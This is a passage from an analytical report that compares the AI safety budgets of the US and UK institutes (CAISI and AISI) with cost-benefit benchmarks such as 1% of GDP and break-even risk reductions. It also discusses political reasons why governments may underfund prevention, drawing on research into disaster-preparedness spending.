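NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which sets out the administration's request, gives slightly higher 2026 figures of $56 million for AI and a base of $11 million for CAISI. NIST gives no reason for the difference. The $56 million is consistent with Congress's instructions, which set a minimum for the AI programme, but the $11 million is slightly above the stated maximum for CAISI. The 2027 base includes an allowance for rising costs, but it is less than $1 million for the entire AI programme. CAISI therefore probably has $10 million to $11 million a year.

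Actual spending can also differ considerably from appropriations. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million. For 2026 it expected to commit $70 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. NIST's laboratory account carried over $81 million of unused money from 2025, which would explain how the AI programme could spend more than Congress had newly provided. A single year's spending is therefore a poor measure of what Congress intended. NIST reports these commitments for its whole AI programme, not for CAISI alone.

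### The request for fiscal 2027

The administration has requested more than double CAISI's budget, from a base of $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides that NIST's budget director and policy director presented in June, shows an increase from $11 million to $28 million.

The discrepancy probably comes from the starting point. NIST's AI programme would grow by $17 million, from $56 million in 2026 to $73 million in 2027. About $0.9 million of the increase covers rising costs across the programme, and the remaining $16.1 million is new money for CAISI. The slides seem to assign the full $17 million to CAISI, so the $27 million in the formal submission is the better figure.

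About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST plans 34 new posts, including five AI research scientists, five specialists in evaluating AI and two experts in offensive hacking. It expects to fill the posts gradually, so pay and benefits would take up only about $5 million in the first year. Research contracts would receive $3 million and equipment nearly $2 million, and most of the rest would go to outside services and communications.

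NIST expects the budget increase to let CAISI publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year from 2029 instead of five. This is a modest gain for a budget that more than doubles, although CAISI also does testing that it doesn't publish.

Not all of this work is about safety. NIST says the increase is meant to speed up AI innovation and spread American AI abroad, and part of the research money is for promoting frontier AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST also lists tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, which clearly belong in the narrow count. The request doesn't separate the two kinds of work, so counting all $27 million as safety spending overstates the amount.

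CAISI's $16 million is the only programme increase in the administration's request for NIST, which would cut the agency's budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of that fall comes from removing one-off projects that members of Congress had added, but NIST's regular work would also lose money. Funding would fall from base levels by 32% for quantum technology and 35% for biotechnology, and cyber security would lose $4.5 million. If a broad count of AI safety spending included NIST's cyber security research, that cut would offset part of CAISI's gain.

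### What Congress might do

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. That is twice CAISI's current budget but $7 million less than the administration has requested for fiscal 2027.

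Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher sum and promised to work on it. FedScoop reports that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, would have voted for the amendment. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told the committee in July that CAISI could use more money, partly because it has to compete with companies for staff, but he didn't name an amount.

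Outside groups have been similarly vague about how much to spend. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined 25 companies, universities and other organisations in a letter asking Congress to increase NIST's AI funding. They argued that NIST and CAISI needed more resources but did not propose a sum. The $100 million is the largest specific figure that a member of Congress has formally proposed in this debate, and Obernolte based it on his judgement of the workload, not on a costed plan.

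Even if Obernolte's bill became law and authorised $100 million a year, CAISI would receive no extra money until Congress appropriated it. Congress does that through the annual spending bills, on which the House and Senate still disagree. According to Gates and Szakal, the House version would give NIST $1.3 billion, including $725 million for its laboratory programmes, which is $118 million less than in 2026 and slightly below the administration's request. Any increase for CAISI would have to fit within that smaller total, leaving less for NIST's other research.

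The Senate published its text in November. The summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields the money should support, but has no separate figure for CAISI. Fiscal 2027 has begun without a full-year budget, and a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December. Such laws normally continue the previous year's rate of spending, which for CAISI would be about $10 million a year.

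| Figure for CAISI | Amount | What it is | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriation | Passed in January 2026 |
| Fiscal 2027, administration | $27 million | Request | Congress has not decided |
| Fiscal 2027 to 2032, House bill | $20 million a year | Authorization | Approved by committee in June |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Authorization | Withdrawn |

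### Institutes in other countries

Most of the other institutes began work in 2024 or 2025, and the figures available for them date mainly from their founding, so their current budgets may differ.

Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 and promised it C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year. Australia announced an institute in November 2025 and committed A$29.9 million to it. Singapore gave the role to Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, which had started in 2022 with S$50 million. Only part of that money belongs in the narrow count, because the centre also studies privacy and other aspects of digital trust.

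Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside larger public bodies, so staff numbers are a better guide to their size than money. Japan's institute, part of an agency that promotes information technology, had a few dozen staff in its early years. South Korea's belongs to a national electronics research institute, which planned for it to have about 30. India chose a network of universities and research centres instead of a central laboratory. Its national AI programme set aside about ₹20 crore (₹200 million) for safe and trusted AI, or about 0.2% of a total budget of more than ₹10,000 crore. More than two-fifths of the budget went to computing power.

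The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers and seek fines, while AISI and CAISI rely mostly on voluntary cooperation. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, but one of its units deals with AI safety while others promote research, innovation and the use of AI in industry. Counting all 125 as safety staff would overstate the EU's effort, but excluding the people who enforce the rules would leave out safety work that AISI and CAISI hardly do.

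### Public research grants

Governments also pay outside scientists to work on AI safety, partly through their institutes' budgets. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as people intend. The project's funding grew from £15 million at launch to about £27 million by early 2026. Its backers include Canada's institute, technology companies and charities, so not all of it is British public spending. Any part that AISI pays is already included in its £60 million a year.

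The Safeguarded AI programme is separate from AISI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British body that funds high-risk research, announced it in 2024 with £59 million over several years. The programme's researchers aim to produce mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a defined setting, such as controlling an electricity grid. ARIA has room to expand this work because DSIT plans to raise ARIA's budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. That budget covers every field ARIA supports, so it belongs in neither count.

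In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, offered $20 million in 2023 for a programme on the safety of systems that learn from data. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy paid part of it. The full $20 million is about 0.2% of the $8.75 billion that Congress gave the NSF for fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ also lists $30 million for a pilot that gives researchers access to computing power and data for AI. The pilot is open to anyone working on AI, including safety researchers, so it is better not to count it as safety spending.

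The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds several projects on the reliability of military AI, including one that tests whether an enemy could deceive or sabotage it. This work belongs in the broad count because it aims to keep military systems working under attack. The European AI Office offered about €9 million in a 2025 tender for outside help with testing general-purpose models, including for biological and cyber threats and loss of control. That contract clearly belongs in the narrow count. It is worth about as much as CAISI's annual budget but covers several years.

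### Cautious totals

The table collects the main figures. It leaves out requests and authorizations because neither provides any money.

| Government and item | Year or period | Amount | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AISI's existing plan | 2026/27 | £60 million | Narrow |
| UK, extra money for AISI | 2026 Budget, period not stated | £120 million | Narrow |
| UK, National Agentic Security Unit | 2026 Budget, period not stated | £40 million | Narrow |
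| UK, AI biosecurity | 2026 Budget, period not stated | £165 million | Broad only |
| UK, cyber defence | 2026 Budget, period not stated | £154 million | Broad only |
| UK, Safeguarded AI | Several years from 2024 | £59 million | Narrow |
| US, CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Narrow |
| US, rest of NIST's AI work | Fiscal 2026 | At least $45 million | Broad only |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | Five years from 2024 | C$50 million | Narrow |
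| Australia, AI Safety Institute | Announced in 2025 | A$29.9 million | Narrow |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | From 2022 | S$50 million | Mostly broad |

The yearly figures below are based on a rounded exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound and the assumption that Britain will spend the new money in its 2026 Budget evenly over three years. They cover only the British and American institutes, NIST's other AI work and the items in that Budget.

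| Yearly spending, UK and US | Before the Budget's new money | With the new money |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | $88 million | $157 million |
| Broad count | $133 million | $341 million |

Britain provides most of the money in both counts. Its existing plan for AISI alone is nearly eight times CAISI's appropriation, although the American economy is many times larger. Once the new money arrives, Britain's share of the narrow count will exceed 90% unless Congress increases CAISI's budget. Even if Congress approved the full $27 million request, the United States would still spend far less than Britain.

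Both counts depend heavily on how quickly Britain spends the new money. If it spent all the money in a single year, that year's narrow count would be nearly $300 million and its broad count about $760 million, but both would then fall. If the money had to last five years, the narrow count would be about $130 million and the broad count about $260 million.

The smaller institutes and research programmes would add tens of millions of dollars a year. A cautious total for the narrow count is therefore $100 million to $200 million a year, with the lower end closer to present spending and the upper end closer to what Britain's new plans imply. A reasonable range for the broad count is $150 million to $400 million, but it is much less certain and probably too low. It includes Britain's new biosecurity and cyber programmes but no comparable American ones, because US agencies rarely separate the work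 that AI has prompted from the rest of their biosecurity and cyber budgets.

Some relevant spending is secret. The US National Security Agency has had an AI Security Center since 2023, but the agency's budget is classified. Public bodies also lend staff to safety work and give researchers computing time without recording either as AI safety spending. Including all this could raise the broad count substantially. It is less likely to change the narrow count by a large factor, unless an intelligence agency has a programme for testing advanced AI that is much bigger than AISI.

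## How large the gap is

In most runs of Jones's published model, the best level of spending is at least 1% of American GDP, or about $310 billion a year. That is 31,000 times CAISI's $10 million budget. The table makes the same comparison for other budgets, using 1% of British GDP, or about £30 billion, for Britain. The last two rows are based on the assumption that the government spends the new Budget money evenly over three years.

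| Budget | Amount a year | 1% of GDP divided by the budget |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 31,000 |
| CAISI, requested for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 11,500 |
| All of NIST's AI work, fiscal 2026 | $55 million | 5,600 |
| AISI, existing plan | £60 million | 500 |
| AISI, with its new money | £100 million | 300 |
| UK broad count, with all the new money | £220 million | 140 |

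One percent of US GDP would be 11,000 times CAISI's 2027 budget if that budget were the $28 million on Gates and Szakal's slides, and 3,100 times if it were the $100 million that Obernolte proposed and withdrew. The American gap would be large even if NIST's entire 2026 budget counted as AI safety spending, which would be far too generous. That budget is $1.18 billion, excluding projects added by individual members of Congress, and 1% of GDP is about 260 times as much.

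Britain's ratio was about 450 in 2025/26, when DSIT gave AISI £66 million. The planned cut to £60 million raised it to 500. The ratio would be 250 if the new £120 million from HM Treasury covered two years instead of three, and about 360 if it covered five. Counting the Budget's whole AI package, which techUK also puts at more than £700 million, would lower it to about 100.

The United States would have to give CAISI $620 million a year to match Britain's present ratio of 500, and about $1 billion a year to match the ratio of 300. The second amount is also what Shulman and Thornley would spend each year on AI safety and governance.

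The British ratios use Jones's percentages, which he derived from an American value of life equal to about 110 times GDP per person. British safety regulators use a value of only about 52 times British GDP per person. Halving the value of life nearly halves the best level of spending in Jones's published baseline. If the British benchmark fell in the same proportion, 1% of GDP would become about half a percent, and AISI's ratio would drop from 500 to about 240.

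### Break-even risk reductions

The break-even risk reduction is the smallest fall in risk that would make a budget worth spending, however far that budget is below the ideal. At $10 million per death prevented, CAISI's $10 million budget is worth spending if it prevents at least one expected death. That is equivalent to lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 342 million Americans by about 3 in a billion.

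The British Treasury's appraisal manual, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), calls such a threshold a switching value, the point at which a change in one assumption stops a proposal from being good value for money. The manual tells officials to calculate switching values at least for their preferred option.

The calculation for AISI needs a British value of life, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, publishes one for its own cost-benefit analyses. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2.264 million in 2025 prices, of which £1.694 million is for the loss of life itself and £570,000 is for financial costs such as lost output and health care. At that value, AISI's £60 million has to prevent about 27 expected deaths to break even. Britain has roughly 69 million people, so this is equivalent to lowering the chance of a catastrophe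 that kills everyone in the country by about 380 in a billion, or 1 in 2.6 million.

| Budget for one year | Expected deaths it must prevent | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, $10 million | 1 | 3 in a billion |
| CAISI, $27 million | 2.7 | 8 in a billion |
| AISI, £60 million | 27 | 380 in a billion |
| AISI, £100 million | 44 | 640 in a billion |

At current budgets, AISI's threshold is about 130 times CAISI's. This ratio is the product of three differences. AISI has nearly eight times as much money, Britain has a fifth as many people to protect, and its official value of life is less than a third of the American one. HSE warns that its values are uncertain and recommends testing results with other values. With the American value of $10 million per life, AISI's threshold would be about 1 in 9 million. Counting only the human cost of a death, it would be 1 in 1.9 million.

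Delay raises the thresholds somewhat. If the benefit arrives ten years after the money is spent, CAISI has to lower the risk by about 4 in a billion at a 3% discount rate and 6 in a billion at 7%. The assumed death toll has a larger effect. If the catastrophe killed one person in ten instead of everyone, each threshold would be ten times as high.

The share of a risk that an institute would have to remove is easier to judge than a chance of 3 in a billion. At Jones's benchmark of a 1% chance of extinction, a year of CAISI's work pays for itself if it removes 1 part in 3.4 million of that risk, and a year of AISI's work if it removes 1 part in 26,000. Suppose that a catastrophe is on its way and that a year of testing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the flaw behind it. Suppose also that, if it does, there is a 1 in 300 chance that the developer acts on the warning and would not have found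 the flaw alone. The testing then removes 1 part in 300,000 of the risk, which is more than ten times what CAISI needs to break even but less than a tenth of what AISI needs.

Those odds are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. AISI also does much more testing and research than CAISI, so its odds ought to be better. Still, the example shows that CAISI's budget is very easy to justify, while AISI must have a small but real effect on the risk to justify its own.

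Even without preventing an extinction, CAISI would break even if it prevented a single $10 million loss from a cyberattack, and AISI would if it prevented £60 million of such losses. But the net effect is what counts, so an institute whose tests gave developers false confidence in a dangerous system could fall short of breaking even at a threshold as low as 3 in a billion.

### Why the two measures differ

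The ratio depends on what hundreds of billions of dollars would achieve, while the break-even figure depends only on the money already in the budget. Suppose the town below the dam employs one inspector at $50,000 a year. Removing the whole risk is worth $100 million to the town, so the inspector is worth the salary if the inspections remove 1/2,000 of the risk. Repairing the gates and thickening the wall would also be worthwhile, at a cost of $15 million, so the town should spend about 300 times what it does now. If the price of both jobs then rose until neither was worth doing, the town should spend nothing beyond the inspector's salary. The ratio would fall from 300 to 1, but the inspections would still break even at 1/2,000 of the risk.

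The ratio can fall to zero just as suddenly in Jones's model. He maps the combinations of effectiveness assumptions under which a country should spend at least half a percent of GDP, and notes that a map of the combinations that justify any spending at all looks extremely similar. Half a percent of American GDP is about 15,000 times CAISI's budget. Under nearly all of the combinations, then, the United States should spend either nothing or at least 15,000 times CAISI's budget, which a single ratio of 31,000 doesn't show.

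On Jones's baseline curve with an initial risk of 1%, the same formula implies that even CAISI's present budget fails a cost-benefit test. The first $10 million lowers the chance of extinction by about 1.1 in a billion, less than the 3 in a billion that CAISI needs. Spending 1% of GDP for a decade also fails, because it would cut the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, less than the required 0.09 or so. Both pass if the initial risk is 5%.

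In this calculation, CAISI and a programme 31,000 times its size either both meet their thresholds or both miss them, because Jones's curve is nearly straight over this range. In practice, each of the first few dozen people who test a new model for its ability to help make biological weapons probably finds more than the ten-thousandth would. If so, CAISI could easily meet its threshold, but that wouldn't be evidence that $310 billion would be well spent.

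### How the choices move the ratio

Switching between the narrow and broad counts changes the American ratio by a factor of 5.5 and the British ratio, after the Budget, by about two. The choice of estimate for justified spending matters far more. The table compares several published estimates with three budgets: CAISI's, the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, and the narrow count for all governments, which is between $100 million and $200 million a year.

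| Yearly yardstick for the United States | Times CAISI's budget | Times NIST's AI budget | Times the worldwide narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's simulation average, $2.5 trillion | 250,000 | 45,000 | 12,500 to 25,000 |
| 1% of GDP, $310 billion | 31,000 | 5,600 | 1,550 to 3,100 |
| Shulman and Thornley's ceiling for a 0.1-point cut in three risks, $65 billion | 6,500 | 1,200 | 325 to 650 |
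| Jones's rough estimate with ten years of cost counted, $56 billion | 5,600 | 1,000 | 280 to 560 |
| Shulman and Thornley's AI measures, $1 billion | 100 | 18 | 5 to 10 |
| Tournament post's ceiling for removing 1% of the AI risk, $0.3 billion | 30 | 5 | 1.5 to 3 |

The worldwide column converts pounds to dollars at $1.30. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives AISI's new £120 million as $161 million, a rate of $1.34. Using that rate would lower those ratios by no more than 3%.

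The largest ratios come from comparing budgets with ceilings on justified spending, especially when a total is divided by a yearly budget. By simple multiplication, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth $34 trillion to Americans, or 3.4 million times CAISI's yearly budget. But the $34 trillion is for protection against a danger spread over a decade or more, and ten years of CAISI cost $100 million, so the fair ratio is 340,000. Jones's own ceiling of 60% of a year's GDP is about 190,000 times that ten-year cost. All these ratios compare the budget with a ceiling rather than with optimal spending.

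The choice between one country and the world can raise the ratio as well as lower it. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1% of it is $1.2 trillion, or 6,000 to 12,000 times the worldwide narrow count. That is about four times the ratio for 1% of American output, but it assumes that every country should spend the same share of its income as the United States.

Counting lives abroad also makes a national institute easier to justify. According to *The Green Book 2026*, British officials normally calculate costs and benefits for UK society alone. But a catastrophe that killed everyone in Britain would probably kill people in other countries too. If officials valued every life in the world at the British figure, AISI's threshold would fall from 1 in 2.6 million to about 1 in 310 million.

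### The claim of three orders of magnitude

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post summarising Jones's paper, claims that AI safety gets less than a thousandth of the funding it should. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. According to the post, Jones's paper justifies spending 1% to 8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States, while worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 was just over $100 million. The justified spending is therefore about 3,000 to 15,000 times the actual spending.

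The arithmetic behind the lower figure is sound. Other conversions of 1% of GDP, such as the $300 billion in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, differ only slightly. The upper figure is a mistake, because $1.5 trillion is about 5% of GDP, not 8%. Using 8% would give about $2.3 trillion and a ratio of 23,000. The post also divides what the United States should spend by actual world spending, which makes the gap look smaller than a comparison within the United States would.

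The claim holds only if the benchmark is about 1% of GDP or more and spending is counted narrowly. On those terms it still holds after the new British funding, though by a smaller margin. If the narrow count has reached $200 million worldwide, the ratio is about 1,550. At the top of the broad count's range, $400 million, the ratio is 775 and the claim fails.

The claim of a thousandfold gap is strongest for the American government. CAISI gets less than a thousandth of every benchmark in the table except the last two, which are the cost of a short list of AI measures and the value of removing just 1% of the risk. For Britain taken by itself, the claim fails on every count, since even AISI's existing plan leaves a ratio of only 500.

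The benchmark is the weakest part of the comparison. When Jones's model counts all ten years of spending as a cost, the best budget at a 1% risk is zero, so AI safety is not underfunded. At a 5% risk, the best budget is $2.6 trillion, and the gap exceeds a factor of 10,000. The model's spending percentages also include private spending, which the public budgets leave out. Gilson quotes Jones as saying, more loosely, that he can't name the right amount but it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is easier to defend than a factor of 1,000, but it is also wrong wherever the best amount is zero.

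A commenter on the post, Midtermist12, objected instead to the value Jones places on a life. Charities recommended by GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people, save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, which is 1/2,000 of the $10 million Jones uses. At that price, CAISI's budget could save 2,000 people. To do as well, counting lives everywhere equally, CAISI would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 240 in a billion each year. That is 80 times its present threshold, but it would still reduce a 1% risk by only 1 part in 41,000.

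The objection is much stronger against a budget of $310 billion a year, which would save 62 million lives annually at $5,000 each. To match that, AI safety spending would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points every year, a rate that would eliminate a 1% risk in 16 months. But no charity could save lives at $5,000 each on that scale, as the commenter partly conceded by mentioning bottlenecks in global health work, so a smaller reduction in risk would be enough to match what charities could achieve.

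Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers in their own terms, using a standard value of life and counting only American lives, rather than ranking good causes. Britain's *The Green Book 2026* partly supports that reply. It tells officials to use measures such as benefit-cost ratios only to compare options with the same objective, and not to rank, say, a research institute against a vaccination programme. But it also tells them to value the resources a proposal uses at their worth in the best alternative use, and a government that cared equally about lives abroad would have better uses for much of the $310 billion.

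## The case that governments spend too little for political reasons

On one view, the cost-benefit calculations are roughly right, and budgets are small because political institutions are bad at paying for this kind of protection. This view doesn't depend on the largest ratios. Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion a year for AI safety would pay for itself over a decade if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, and Congress gives CAISI a hundredth of that. If Congress also underspends on flood protection, whose benefits are much easier to measure, doubts about AI forecasts can't fully explain the small AI safety budgets.

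Several political mechanisms could lead governments to spend too little. Evidence from decades of disaster spending supports some of them, while others are plausible but mostly lack evidence.

### Cost-benefit tests for rules, last year's level for budgets

American officials use the value of a statistical life mainly when they write regulations. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have ordered agencies to show that the benefits of major rules exceed their costs. Shulman and Thornley write that courts must strike down arbitrary or capricious rules, and have done so when agencies paid too little attention to costs and benefits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court indicated that agencies may not impose rules whose costs significantly exceed their benefits.

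These tests stop an agency from issuing a rule that costs too much, but they don't require anyone to propose a programme that would be worth its cost. They also don't bind Congress when it sets budgets, so a member who wants to keep CAISI's budget at $10 million doesn't have to show that a larger one would fail a cost-benefit test.

Congress usually starts from what a programme received last year and weighs competing claims on a limited budget, so new protective programmes can easily miss out on funding. For example, Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention when it turned President Biden's Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act.

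CAISI met a similar obstacle this year. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a House rule prevents bills from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. CAISI's ceiling is $20 million, the same amount as in Obernolte's bill. Transformer reports that the rule stopped amendments for more money before members could introduce them. Obernolte publicly said he withdrew his $100 million proposal because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Both accounts may be true. The ceiling is a failure of procedure, but members' caution may be reasonable if they don't know what the money would achieve.

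CAISI has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, obtained outside the normal funding process. The loan is spread over two years and brings CAISI's resources this year to about $15 million. Counting it would lower the ratio of 1% of GDP to CAISI's budget from 31,000 to about 21,000.

Britain offers a partial test of the procedural explanation, because officials there are supposed to appraise spending proposals as well as regulations under the Green Book. If the lack of such a requirement were the main problem in the United States, British spending should be much closer to the justified amount. It is closer, but 1% of British GDP is still 500 times AISI's existing planned spending.

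An appraisal can only compare the options that officials put forward, so ministers can't use it to judge whether a £6 billion institute would be better than a £60 million one unless somebody proposes the larger institute. DSIT also started from the existing budget, much as Congress does, when it said AISI's allotment was meant to "maintain current operations". An outsider would need to see the options in the appraisal to learn whether officials had rejected a far larger AISI on its merits or had never considered one.

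Governments also have a good reason to base each budget on last year's, because they run thousands of programmes and could not recalculate the ideal budget for each one every year. This practice can keep a small budget small, but it doesn't explain why Congress chose a small budget when the institute was new. A political explanation of that choice has to include a reason why legislators gain little from spending more.

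### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters give the president's party credit for spending on natural disasters. The study combined county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and a database of damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. It classed payments such as compensation for lost crops as relief, and work such as flood control and earthquake planning as preparedness.

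Some counties always favour one party, and some flood more often than others. To keep these differences from distorting their results, Healy and Malhotra looked at changes within each county from one election to the next, after removing the national swing. They also adjusted for each county's previous vote and the damage it had suffered.

Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Where that spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

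The government spent accordingly, paying an average of $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Relief per person in the three years before an election grew from $5 to $68 over the period. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding grants to fire departments that were mostly a response to terrorism. Counties also received 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election, while preparedness spending showed no such pattern.

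To find out whether this was a mistake, Healy and Malhotra estimated how much damage preparedness spending prevented. When a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, its damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. For the whole country, 1% more preparedness cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Because most projects last longer than one four-year cycle, Healy and Malhotra also estimated the total benefit, which came to about $15 per dollar assuming 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation.

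The standard error on the damage estimate implies a 95% range of about $3 to $27 around the $15 figure. Even $3 would justify more spending if new projects were as good as the old ones, but Healy and Malhotra warn that they may not be. The $15 is an average for the projects that the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down would probably return somewhat less.

They also examined why voters ignored preparedness. Confusion about which president deserved the credit doesn't seem to explain it, because voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Larger projects won no more votes than smaller ones. Voters did respond to who received the money, since relief paid directly to individuals won votes and relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not.

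That result is discouraging for AI safety, because a testing institute makes no payments to individuals, and the public may never learn of any disaster it prevents.

### Whether voters are indifferent or uninformed

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, they explained the difference between prevention and relief, noted that more spending might require higher taxes, and asked which the government should put first. Respondents chose prevention over relief by 69% to 20%, with strong majorities even among Trump voters and people who distrusted the government.

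Gilens and colleagues then tested how firm these opinions were by showing people nine reasons to favour prevention and ten to favour relief, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had seen only the reasons for it, and 0.72 among those who had first seen the reasons for relief. The corresponding averages for relief were 0.61 and 0.55, so prevention remained more popular. Respondents also preferred hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. Outside the survey, local and state ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other measures.

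People can support prevention in a survey without giving anything up, whereas Healy and Malhotra studied real presidential votes. But the findings are compatible if voters want prevention and don't know who provides it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while few reporters cover a new drainage channel. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think voters care more about help after a disaster than about preparation. Gilens and colleagues report that, in the same research, people who learned what their state spent on preparedness and relief wanted about six times as much of both.

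Preparedness wins a president no votes whether voters are uninformed or indifferent, so the distinction matters little when setting a budget. It matters a lot when choosing a remedy, because publicity could help uninformed voters reward prevention but would do little if voters didn't care.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) tested what affects public support for disaster preparedness. They asked 2,618 Americans how they would divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and whether they would support a dam that reduced future flood damage by $20 million. People who had lived through natural disasters were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else. Patient people were more supportive, and support also rose when the researchers gave respondents more favourable information about what prevention would cost or achieve. The information had similar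 effects on supporters of both parties.

AI safety is at a disadvantage because an official can tell voters what a dam costs and how much damage it should prevent, but nobody has a comparable estimate for testing AI models. If voters respond mainly to evidence that a measure works, the lack of such evidence would explain some of their apparent neglect of AI safety, and better publicity wouldn't remove that part.

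The disaster figures also give a rough idea of how much electoral incentives can explain. Natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, or $85 for every $1 the federal government spent on preparedness. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1% risk of extinction spread over 20 years amounts to an expected loss of about $1.7 trillion a year for Americans. That is $170,000 for every $1 of CAISI's appropriation, a ratio about 2,000 times as large. The disaster figures count only property and crops, so adding deaths would narrow the difference somewhat. Even so, the incentives that hold down spending on preparedness can't alone explain a budget as small as CAISI's. Either some other political force is also holding it down, or Congress doesn't believe that the risk is 1%.

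### Disasters without precedent

Some writers think governments neglect unprecedented dangers, such as a global catastrophe caused by AI, for reasons that don't apply to floods. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, made this argument in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, an early attempt to apply cost-benefit analysis to such risks. One of his reasons is that politicians hold office only for a short time. If a 1% risk is spread evenly over 20 years, the chance that disaster strikes during a particular four-year presidential term is about 0.2%. A president who ignores the risk will almost certainly leave office before that choice can hurt them politically.

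The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener gave more weight to psychology in a 2016 article. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can remember examples, and nobody remembers a global catastrophe. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible deaths. Fear of blame makes officials careful about ordinary accidents, but it is weaker when a disaster might leave no one alive to blame them. Societies often learn to control common dangers by trial and error, but they can't learn that way from an event that destroys them.

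Shulman and Thornley accept that many people find it hard to grasp how likely or how large a global catastrophe might be. They also cite a survey suggesting that people's views can change quickly. Only 23% of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than it is today.

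People whose moral judgement changes may not be willing to pay more, but the amounts needed are small. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans would each pay $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on measures such as refuges for survivors. They would add that sum to what people would pay for their own safety.

Unfamiliarity only partly explains the neglect of AI safety. The United States also underinvests in preparing for familiar dangers such as hurricanes and floods, and Bechtel and Mannino found that living through a disaster didn't make people more willing to pay for preparedness. Lack of experience may therefore not be why governments neglect AI safety.

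The lack of precedent also makes the risk harder to estimate. A legislator who gives little weight to a danger that has never occurred might be making a psychological error or might reasonably doubt the forecasts.

### Free riding

A country that makes AI safer protects everyone but pays the full cost itself. Americans are about 4% of the world's population and the British less than 1%, so if either government counts only its own citizens, it ignores nearly all the lives its spending might save. Every government also has a reason to wait and hope that another one will pay.

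Shulman and Thornley reply that a large country's own gain is enough to justify the spending. Their package passes a cost-benefit test even if foreign lives are left out. The same is true of smaller sums such as CAISI's budget. Its break-even risk reduction of 3 in a billion is based on American lives alone, so the United States would have good reason to fund CAISI even if no other country contributed.

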